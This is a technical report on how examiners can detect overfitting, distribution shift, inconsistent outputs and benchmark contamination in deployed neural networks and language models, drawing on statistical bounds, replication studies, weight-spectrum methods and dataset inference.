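# Detecting overfitting and input-output inconsistency in deployed neural networks

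## What does a held-out score promise about a deployed network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a spreadsheet row or a question, into an output, such as a class name, a number or a passage of text. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match a collection of examples. A network can match these examples without being good at the task, and reading the weights rarely shows whether it is. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, score the finished network on them, and use the score to decide whether to release it.

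A held-out score can be a misleading guide to how a network performs after release. Part of the score may come from overfitting to examples that influenced how the developer built the network, or the inputs may change after release. A network may also give contradictory answers, some of which are wrong regardless of its score. These problems are harder to detect after release because the inputs come from users, mostly without correct answers.

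A *label* is the correct answer for an input. A *loss* is a number for how bad an output is, given the label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Risk* is the expected loss over everything a given source of inputs might produce, so with 0-1 loss it is the error rate. Developers divide their labelled data into a *training set*, which the training procedure uses to adjust the weights, a *validation set*, which they use to compare candidate networks and choose settings, and a *test set*, which they use only for the final score. The validation and test sets are both *held-out sets*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in ten categories, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For convenience, the book openly uses the test images for validation too, which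 would void the guarantee described next.

### The guarantee

Take a finished network and score it on n new labelled examples, each an independent draw from the same source. The average loss on those examples estimates the risk in the way that a poll estimates an election result. For any loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far off the estimate can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

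|true risk − measured risk| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is how much risk of an unlucky sample the examiner will accept. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network gets 8% of the test set wrong, its true error rate is between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, unless the sample was unlucky. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses the inequality to put a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

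The formula does not depend on the number of weights, the kind of network or the kind of input. It holds for a small classifier of loan applications and for a language model behind a web interface, provided that someone can score the answers. But a small margin requires many examples. Halving the margin takes four times as many; 1,000 examples give a margin of 4.3 points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. (*Dive into Deep Learning* gives roughly 15,000 for one point, because it bounds the error in one direction only.) The margin is also wider than necessary for an accurate network, because the inequality has to cover the worst case, an error rate near one half. At a true error rate of 5% and 10,000 examples, two standard deviations come to about 0.44 points.

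Two conditions must hold before this margin applies to a deployed network. The held-out data must have played no part in shaping the network, and the distribution of inputs and labels in use, the *deployment distribution*, must match that of the held-out data, the *source distribution*. Of the two, the inequality needs only the first to bound the risk on the source distribution; the second extends the bound to deployment. The score doesn't show whether either condition holds. The inequality also assumes that the held-out examples are independent, so ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than ten X-rays of ten patients.

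### Data that shaped the network

The same calculation isn't valid on the training set, even though that set is usually larger and already has labels. Nagarajan's thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why the proof fails. For any one network fixed in advance, only a small share of possible datasets would give a misleading score, but the inequality doesn't identify which ones. Training picks the network after the data are collected, and picks it for doing well on them, so the training set may be one of the few that mislead about that particular network. The inequality doesn't rule out this happening every time a network is trained.

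In this report, *overfitting* means scoring better on data that shaped the model than on new data from the same distribution. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores each training example with its label. If all the training inputs are different, it has a perfect training score but can only guess at anything new. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, adds a tolerance ε and says that a model ε-overfits if its average loss on the training set is more than ε below its true risk.

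Repeatedly using a held-out set's scores to choose models can also lead to overfitting to that set, though usually more slowly than with training data. This is called *adaptive overfitting*. A developer tries a network, checks its validation score, changes a setting, tries again and keeps the best network. The validation examples never directly change the weights, but they determine which network is kept, and Schmidt sees little difference in principle between this and ordinary training. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a borrowed cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for significance by chance.

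Reusing a test set does more damage when the developer chooses later networks based on earlier scores. If she lists 1,000 networks beforehand and scores them all on the same 10,000 examples, replacing δ by δ/1,000 in the formula gives a margin that holds for all of them, and it grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. This correction is no longer valid if each network depends on the scores of earlier ones. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, points out that with plain averages the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to the number of questions asked of the data, whereas for questions fixed in advance it grows only with the logarithm. This is a worst case, and *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that such analyses may be too conservative for ordinary practice. It still advises consulting a test set rarely and treating it as a validation set after each round.

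*Contamination* is a cruder problem, in which the training data include questions or answers from a benchmark (a public test set). This is hard to rule out for language models because evaluators do not know what those models were trained on, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out.

### Memorising is not the same as generalising badly

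A network with a perfect training score may do well on new data or no better than chance. Nagarajan's thesis describes an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network until it made no errors on the training images, and it did well on the test images. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network again from scratch. It again reached zero training errors, which it could only do by memorising the labels, but it did no better than chance on the test images.

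Developers routinely keep training deep networks after the training error reaches zero, with far more weights than examples, and larger networks often do better on new data. This goes against decades of standard advice to stop short of fitting the training set perfectly. In one form of this, called *double descent*, error on new data first falls as a model grows, then climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit every training example, and falls again beyond that size. A common explanation is that a large model can fit the same examples in many ways and training tends to find one of the simpler ones, though why it does so is still not fully understood.

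In *benign overfitting*, a model reproduces every wrong label in its training data, yet its predictions on new inputs are close to the best possible. Most of the precise mathematical results are for linear models, and whether overfitting is benign depends on the data, so it isn't safe to assume that an untested network overfits benignly.

By the definition given earlier, a network with no training errors and 5% errors on new data overfits by five percentage points. It is still better than a network with 8% errors on both, which does not overfit at all. Schmidt concedes that the gap may not matter to the model's users if the risk is low enough. It does matter to someone who has only the training score, or who wants to know whether a better model was possible.

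### Data that no longer look the same

The second condition can fail without any fault in the testing. The distribution in question is a joint one, over inputs X and labels Y, and it factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the label. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the source and deployment distributions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts the main types by which factor changes.

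In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the contrast and brightness are unlike anything in the training set.

In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses half of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. If the share of patients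 who are ill rises from 0.1% to 5%, the unchanged network's error rate more than triples, from about 1.05% to about 3.45%.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), the correct answer for a given input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) suggests that after 2020, certain patchy patterns in a chest X-ray that doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia might instead be COVID-19 pneumonia. A network that had learned the old label perfectly would be wrong on those images.

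Real shifts can be hard to classify. In an outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so P(Y|X) changes too, even though label shift is the better description. Lipton and colleagues say label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Several shifts can also happen together, and a change in the mix of subgroups can go unnoticed if the average stays steady.

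A drop in score alone does not show what caused it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) divide the difference between an old test score and a score on newly collected images into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning on the old test set, a distribution gap because the new images differ, and the sampling error of the new set. Only the sampling error can be calculated from a formula, and they write that it is unclear how to separate the other two for a single network.

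### Outputs that disagree

The guarantee concerns average error, not how the errors are distributed. For example, one network might answer each question correctly with 90% probability, while another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a risk of 10%, and a test set that poses each question once cannot distinguish them. Posing each question twice can, because only the first network will sometimes answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly once.

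*Input-output inconsistency* occurs when a network gives different outputs for the same input, or gives outputs for related inputs that cannot all be right. An example of the first kind is a language model that gives two different years for the same treaty in two conversations. An example of the second is a model that answers that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, but answers that the Rhine is longer when the question names the rivers in the opposite order. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, such as the rule that reversing the order of the rivers should not change which one the model says is longer.

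If a question has one right answer and a network gives two conflicting outputs, at least one must be wrong, even without a label to check against. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the outputs are correct, because a network can repeat the same mistake every time. Outputs can also differ without being inconsistent. For example, two good summaries of an article can use different words.

### What an examiner can get at

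Which of these failures someone can look for depends on what they can access after release. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (send queries, observe outputs), white-box access (inspect weights and intermediate computations) and outside-the-box access (code, documentation, data, internal test results). Papers define "grey-box" access differently, so it is safer to state exactly what is accessible than to rely on these labels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes output probabilities in grey-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts, without the weights.

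| What the examiner has | What it opens up |
|---|---|
| Weights | Running the network at will and inspecting its internal activity |
| Training data | Comparing the training score with a fresh one; searching the data for test questions |
| Output probabilities | Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy (*calibration*), given labels; watching confidence on live inputs |
| Text or class name only | Scoring answers to new labelled questions; repeating and rephrasing questions |

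The rows are not successive levels of access. For example, many language models have public weights but secret training data. Outsiders often have only the access in the last row. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to the leading companies' systems as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to queries through an interface. Someone with only query access can estimate how often a model gives each answer by asking the same question many times, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) expects more accurate estimates from the model's output probabilities.

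Labels for live cases may arrive quickly, late or never. The label for a delivery-time forecast arrives within the hour. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Where labels come quickly, an examiner can take a random sample of live cases and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the deployment distribution, and 10,000 cases again give the 1.4-point margin. Late labels give the same margin, but for a period that is already over. Without labels, the examiner has no measured risk to put into the formula and has to rely on assumptions. Lipton and colleagues state that detecting and correcting a shift from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes.

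## How can overfitting be detected in a finished network?

The simplest check is to score the network on its training data and on held-out data and compare the two. Schmidt turns this comparison into a statistical test. Suppose the training score is honest, meaning that it lies within ε/2 of the true risk. Then, for m held-out examples,

P(the two scores differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²m/2)

If the training score is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true value, the probability that it differs from the score on 10,000 held-out examples by more than 2.7 points is at most 5%. An examiner who finds a larger difference can reject the claim that the training score was that accurate. The bound assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so a large difference can also be a sign of distribution shift.

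Comparing a network's training and validation accuracy requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have, and the result is easy to misread. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. After two passes through the data, one copy scored 97% on both the training and the validation images. After 100 passes, the other scored 99.90% on the training images and 98.24% on the validation images. The second copy overfits by 1.66 points, but it is the better network because it classifies more of the validation images correctly.

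A small gap between training and test scores doesn't rule out overfitting, because the test score may be inflated. Suppose a network gets 98% on its training set and 96% on a test set that its developers consulted for months, but would get only 92% on new data. The real gap is six points, but the training and test scores show only two.

### A fresh test set

Collecting new labelled data that nobody has tuned on gives a direct test for overfitting. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, so adaptive overfitting seemed likely. The team drew new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They also followed the original labelling instructions,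 with two graduate students replacing the paid students who had labelled CIFAR-10. The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Write S for the old test set and D for its distribution, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L for the error rate on each. The change in error then splits exactly:

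L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The terms in brackets are the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the sampling error (which Recht and colleagues call the generalisation gap). For 10,000 images, the sampling error is about ±1 point at 95% confidence and ±2 points at 99.99%, far less than eleven points.

The remaining explanations are tuning on the old test set and a difference between the old and new images. A single network's results can't distinguish between them, so the team compared models from across a decade. Later models had more rounds of tuning behind them. If tuning had produced their gains, those gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images, but they grew. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. A CIFAR-10 model that scored 98.4% on the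 old images lost 2.9 points on the new ones, while an older model that scored 88.5% lost 11. The order of the models hardly changed, which would be odd if some of them ranked where they did because of the particular images in the old test set.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order unchanged and keep the later models ahead. They write that ruling this out would probably require a new test set from exactly the same distribution as the old one, which a separate collection effort can't guarantee.

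Recht and colleagues thought accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet's makers had asked crowd workers whether each photograph showed its supposed class, and Recht and colleagues repeated this with at least ten workers per image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who say yes. The researchers built three test sets from one pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new set matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower when it used images above a threshold of 70%, and 2.1 points higher when it used the images with the highest selection frequencies. The choice of selection frequencies, a detail of the cleaning procedure, therefore changed average accuracy by almost 14 points.

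The drop is still puzzling, because the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of it to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear an image is. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If every coin is flipped ten times and only the fair coins that land heads each time are kept, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only half the time in later flips. Flickr photographs were probably less clear on average than those in ImageNet, so a high estimate for a Flickr photograph was more likely to be due to chance.

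When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first measurement, the new images had scored slightly higher. The team then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had been as clear as the originals. Simple reweighting cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for small samples reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the noise in the workers' ratings reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The final estimate depends on that model, but all the corrections made the drop smaller.

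Engstrom and colleagues can't tell how much of the last 3.6 points comes from tuning and how much from other differences in the images. But tuning accounts for at most 3.6 points on average, unless those differences make the new images easier. This strengthens the case against large adaptive overfitting on ImageNet. It also means that an examiner who collects a fresh test set may be measuring the collection procedure as much as the network.

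A developer can avoid this by splitting the test set at the start and hiding one part. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, does this routinely. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. If the split is random, there is no distribution gap, and any difference between scores on the two parts beyond chance is adaptive overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions, covering many kinds of data and models, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

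Entrants' experience has been less uniform. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, mentions numerous forum posts by Kaggle users about inflated public scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move together but can differ considerably, and identifies the competitions where they differed most. A reassuring average over 120 competitions is therefore weak evidence about a single network whose history nobody recorded.

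Researchers have not settled why years of reusing test sets did so little damage. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which limits how much entrants can learn about the test set. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may unintentionally do something similar. They also suggest that the networks people train may be so alike that a thousand attempts amount to far fewer real alternatives. Their data don't favour either explanation. The first would not protect a team that runs an automated search and keeps whichever network scores highest, however narrowly.

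### Only the old test set

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) introduces a test that can be used when new data cannot be collected, because it needs only the network and the original test set. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong, although the correct answer stays the same. The test alters a photograph by shifting it up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 120 shifted versions.

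The examiner first runs the network on each test image and leaves the misclassified images unchanged. For each correctly classified image, the examiner tries the shifted versions and substitutes the one that the network misclassifies with the most confidence. If the network classifies every shifted version correctly, the original image stays. The altered test set contains more errors than the original, so the examiner weights each error by 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would turn into the misclassified image.

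These weights make the new estimate *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over possible test sets. An image x that the network gets wrong has some probability P(x) in the source distribution. It appears more often in the altered data because n neighbours have moved onto it. If each neighbour is as likely as x, x's new probability is P(x)(1 + n), and the weight brings it back to P(x). The sum of P(x) over all the images the network gets wrong is the true error rate.

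Overfitting can make the ordinary error rate and the new estimate disagree, as an invented example shows. Four equally likely photographs are small shifts of one another, and the network gets three right and one wrong, so its true error rate on them is 25%. If the test set contains all four, the procedure replaces each of the three correctly classified photographs with the misclassified one. It then counts four errors, each weighted by a quarter, out of four images, which also gives 25%. But if the developers have tuned the network until it gets every test image right, and the test set holds only the three easy photographs, the ordinary error rate is 0%. The new estimate is still 25%, because it counts three errors, each weighted by a quarter, out of three images. A large disagreement between the two estimates is therefore evidence that the network and the test set are not independent.

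The argument holds only if a small shift changes neither a photograph's label nor its likelihood. Werpachowski and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for ImageNet, where photographers put objects anywhere in the frame. They exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their images are centred.

To check the test, they applied it to the VGG16 network and the 1.27 million images it was trained on, where dependence was certain. The test rejected independence at a confidence level of 99.9994%. With weaker alterations, such as random shifts, it detected no dependence even on these training images. On the ImageNet test set, the p-value was 0.96, and only a value near zero would be evidence against independence. They also trained 120 copies of another network, ResNet50, and pooled the results, which gave a p-value of 1.

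In practice the test can reveal overfitting but can hardly rule it out, so this result is weak evidence that there was none. On samples of the training set about as large as the test set, the method failed to detect overfitting that was certainly there, and Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too weak. They also give reasons why there may have been no overfitting to find. One is that training an ImageNet network had until recently cost too much for people to try many designs, though that reason has weakened since 2019.

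### Signs inside the network

Chatterjee and Mishchenko consider a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. All the existing data are public, so the buyer has no fresh examples, and a lookup table would pass any test on the old ones. Their method, *Counterfactual Simulation*, uses the network's weights and the training data, both of which the buyer has. It first translates the model into a circuit of logic gates, in which every internal signal is 0 or 1. In a lookup table, some signals switch on for exactly one training example. The method finds rare values, those that occur for at most l training examples, and flips them while running the training set through the circuit. If accuracy collapses, the model was relying on signals that single out particular examples.

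They tried it on the two MNIST networks described earlier and on a third trained on random labels, which scored 91% on its training set and 10%, or chance, on validation images. With l set at 64, training accuracy fell by about 1.4 points for the network trained for two passes, 20 points for the one trained for 100 passes and 45 points for the one trained on random labels. The networks with larger train-test gaps thus lost more accuracy. The circuits had 35 to 52 million gates, and a typical run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Flipping signals at random, without regard to rarity, did not distinguish the first two networks.

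The ranking broke down across different kinds of model. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, held up better when trained on random labels than the good two-pass network did. The result also depends on how the circuit is built, even if the function it computes stays the same. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by arranging a lookup table as a balanced tree with hardly any rare signals, so the method does not protect the buyer it was meant for. Even among honestly built networks, the one that lost 20 points was the most accurate of the three.

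Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023), in *Quantifying Overfitting*, measure overfitting without the training data. They need the network's last layer, the internal description of each image that feeds into it, and a small labelled sample of test images. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class and compares each list with that description. They measure the angle between the description and the weights of the correct class, then the angle between the description and the *null space* of the other classes' weights, which is the set of directions for which those weights give zero. They add the two angles, usually counting the second as negative, and treat a higher sum as a sign of more overfitting.

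The paper's figures give little support to this reading. Of eleven networks trained on CIFAR-10, the one with the lowest sum, 32.3, had a train-test gap of 5.21 points. Another had a gap of only 0.25 points but a sum of 43.7, so it would rank as more overfitted by this method. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between the sum and the gap works out at only about 0.17, while the correlation between a low sum and high test accuracy is about 0.62. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, two networks with gaps of 34 and 11 points had almost the same sum. The sum seems to follow accuracy more than overfitting, and anyone with the labelled images it requires can measure accuracy directly.

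*Membership inference* tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, without examining the network's internals. The simplest version needs only queries and labels. The examiner guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the network answers it correctly. One of Rezaei and Sabokrou's networks scored 100% on its training set and 84% on test images, so this method would flag every training image and also 84% of the test images. The 16-point difference equals the train-test gap. Stronger versions use the network's confidence, or compare it with networks trained without the example, and can identify individual examples that the network has memorised even when the average gap is small.

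To measure how often such guesses are right, the examiner needs some examples known to be in the training set and others known not to be. Both groups must come from the same distribution, because otherwise the attack may only be detecting other differences between them. A successful attack is good evidence of memorisation, which is serious if the training data are private, but it is not evidence that the network performs poorly on new data. *Dataset inference*, which people use on language models, combines weak signals of this kind from many examples.

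### Collapse after long training

If the supplier provides the training log, an examiner can check whether the validation error started to rise while the training error continued to fall, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Some researchers train a separate classifier on the logs of networks known to overfit, so that it can detect the same pattern in a new log. However, a finished network often comes without its log, and a validation curve is unreliable if the validation set is poor.

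The curve can also mislead because of *grokking*, in which a network reaches a near-perfect training score, stays close to chance on test data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. Someone who checked the curve before the improvement would wrongly conclude that the network was never going to generalize. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe a further stage they call *anti-grokking*. If training continues for long enough after the improvement, test accuracy collapses while training accuracy stays perfect. A network in this state looks the same as one that has yet to improve if only the two scores are compared.

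They look for the difference in the weights, using neither data nor logs. Their tool, WeightWatcher, which Martin created, builds on his earlier work with Michael Mahoney on the spectra of weight matrices. A layer's weights form a table W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. If the entries were independent random numbers with variance σ² and no extreme values, theory says that in a large table nearly all the eigenvalues would lie below

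σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

which is 4σ² for a square table. The tool shuffles the entries of W at random, calculates the eigenvalues and counts those well above this edge. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, call these outliers *Correlation Traps*. Shuffling destroys any pattern in where the weights sit, so an outlier that survives it must come from the values themselves, for example from a few very large weights.

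In one experiment they trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps, or about two million passes through the data. Neither hidden layer had any traps before the improvement or at its height. By the end of the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. A penalty on large weights reduced both the number of traps in the first layer and the fall in accuracy. They saw the same pattern in a language-model architecture trained on invented facts, and in a small network that learned addition on a clock face:

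| Clock addition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| After grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Late collapse | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

According to the February paper, measures such as the overall size of the weights followed the earlier stages but missed the collapse.

The network in the first row of the table overfits by 60 points but has no traps, which is a problem for using traps as a general test. Prakash and Martin accept this and claim only that traps mark this particular kind of collapse. The counts also differ somewhat between papers. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy in the digit experiment, while the May 2026 paper lists none. By the 2025 count, the second layer has the same number of traps at peak accuracy as after the collapse.

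Traps can also be harmless. To tell which are harmful, Prakash and Martin replace a trap with a random vector, feed the network random inputs and measure how much its outputs change. They label a trap harmful if replacing it noticeably changes test accuracy in either direction, and in many cases accuracy fell further. "Influential" would be a better word, since a part whose removal makes the network worse was presumably doing something useful. They also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published. They call this screening evidence, not proof of harm. The counts come without test scores or training histories to check them against.

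Other researchers have tested whether any measure of this sort predicts performance on new data. Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, invited formulas that take a trained network and its training data and predict how its train-test gap compares with those of other networks. The organisers scored the formulas on networks that the entrants had not seen. In the same year, Dziugaite and colleagues tested many existing measures across a range of settings and found that even those that did well on average failed badly in some settings. Both studies compared the gaps of several related networks. An examiner usually has a harder task, because a buyer with one finished network has a score and nothing to compare it with.

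## Has a language model learned its benchmarks rather than the task?

For a language model, an outsider usually can't compare the training score with the held-out score. Most developers keep their training data secret, and the data may include much of the public web, where the benchmarks are also available. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software bugs from 12 public code repositories. The model has to repair each bug so that the code passes tests it can't see, but the programmers' own repair is already online. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, for the source repositories of six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of them. More than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still in the repositories' current code, so a developer who collects recent public code will pick up many of the answers.

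A model can also learn a benchmark without contamination. Its developer might train it on imitations of the questions or tune it to the expected answer format. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from leaking the actual test questions. Either can raise the score above what the model would get on new questions, but only a leak leaves traces of particular test items.

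### What a leaked test set does to the score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by deliberately training models on test data. They took the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of it into ordinary web text. They then trained a separate model from scratch on each mixture, at five sizes from 34 to 344 million weights.

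Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up a large share of the training text, about 2%.

The models' probabilities changed much sooner than their accuracy. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a reference solution is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. From the clean models' losses, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.594 that no amount of training on clean text would get below, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 3% per token. One copy of the test set in the training data took almost every model below that floor, and with 316 copies the estimated floor was 0.0347, or about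 97% per token. The floor is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value is doubtful, but one copy clearly changed the probabilities while accuracy stayed the same.

When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. But the clean models solved at most 0.04% of problems, so the experiment can't show how memorising solutions would affect a model that can already do some mathematics. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, and longer training on fresh text weakened the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds of ten and 100 copies may therefore be quite different for a commercial model.

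### Searching the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for benchmark questions. The usual method looks for *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words, that a test question shares with a training document. A long match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the answer was there too or that the model remembers either. A reading test built on encyclopaedia articles will match any training data that contains those articles, even if nobody leaked the questions. If the search finds nothing, the data may still contain translated or paraphrased versions of the questions, or copies with small edits that break up the matching runs.

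Benchmark makers can make the search easier by putting a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then remove any document that contains it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) urges them to do so strictly. An outsider can also test a model by giving it the first half of the string and asking for the rest. Nobody could guess the rest, so a correct answer proves that the model trained on a document containing the string, though that document might have been a web page about the benchmark rather than the test itself. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model did not train on the test, because people copy questions without the string, and a model can train on a string without memorising it.

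### Traces in the output probabilities

An examiner without the training data can still look for the kind of trace that Schaeffer and colleagues measured, if the model's output probabilities are available. But membership inference on a single question is unreliable, because many passages are easy to predict and get a high probability whether or not they were in the training data.

Dataset inference pools weak signals from many questions. It needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark, and a reference set that the model was certainly not trained on. The examiner computes the model's loss and similar measures for every item in part of each set, then fits a simple formula that separates suspect items from reference items. A statistical test on the remaining items checks whether the suspect items still score as more likely to have been in the training data. In the original method, a p-value below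 0.1 counts as a detection.

As with membership inference, the result is valid only if the two sets come from nearly the same distribution. Suppose the benchmark's questions are short and the examiner's new ones are slightly longer and odder. A model trained on neither set may still predict the short questions better, and the test will then wrongly indicate that it was trained on the benchmark. Collecting more questions makes this error more likely, since even a slight difference in style becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. A good reference set is also hard to find for an old benchmark, because its makers have usually published every question, whereas Kaggle withholds a random subset.

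Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference and two methods that don't need a natural reference set on models whose training data were known. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small language model to generate an artificial reference set. CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each question and checks whether this lowers the probability the model assigns to the question. An extra example usually raises the probability of unfamiliar material, so CoDeC treats frequent drops as a sign that the model has already learned the dataset.

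Together the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Dataset inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, CoDeC in 71 of 144 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 25 of 47.

Dataset inference did best when the conditions suited it, with matched training and test portions of a large text collection. There it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and in the other four it failed to recognise web pages that the models had trained on. CoDeC reported training in all 32 cases, but the models had not trained on the text in half of them, so it was right only half the time.

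Dataset inference did worse on real benchmarks. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but not on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, or DROP, a reading test. With each benchmark's own test questions as the reference set, dataset inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three sizes of the model, but it also wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions for all three. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the published training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction, which is enough to cause false positives.

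Dataset inference also failed to detect any of the seven medical models known to have trained on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because a benchmark is too small to teach the helper model to write convincing text. When the helper model had far more text to learn from, the method's correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

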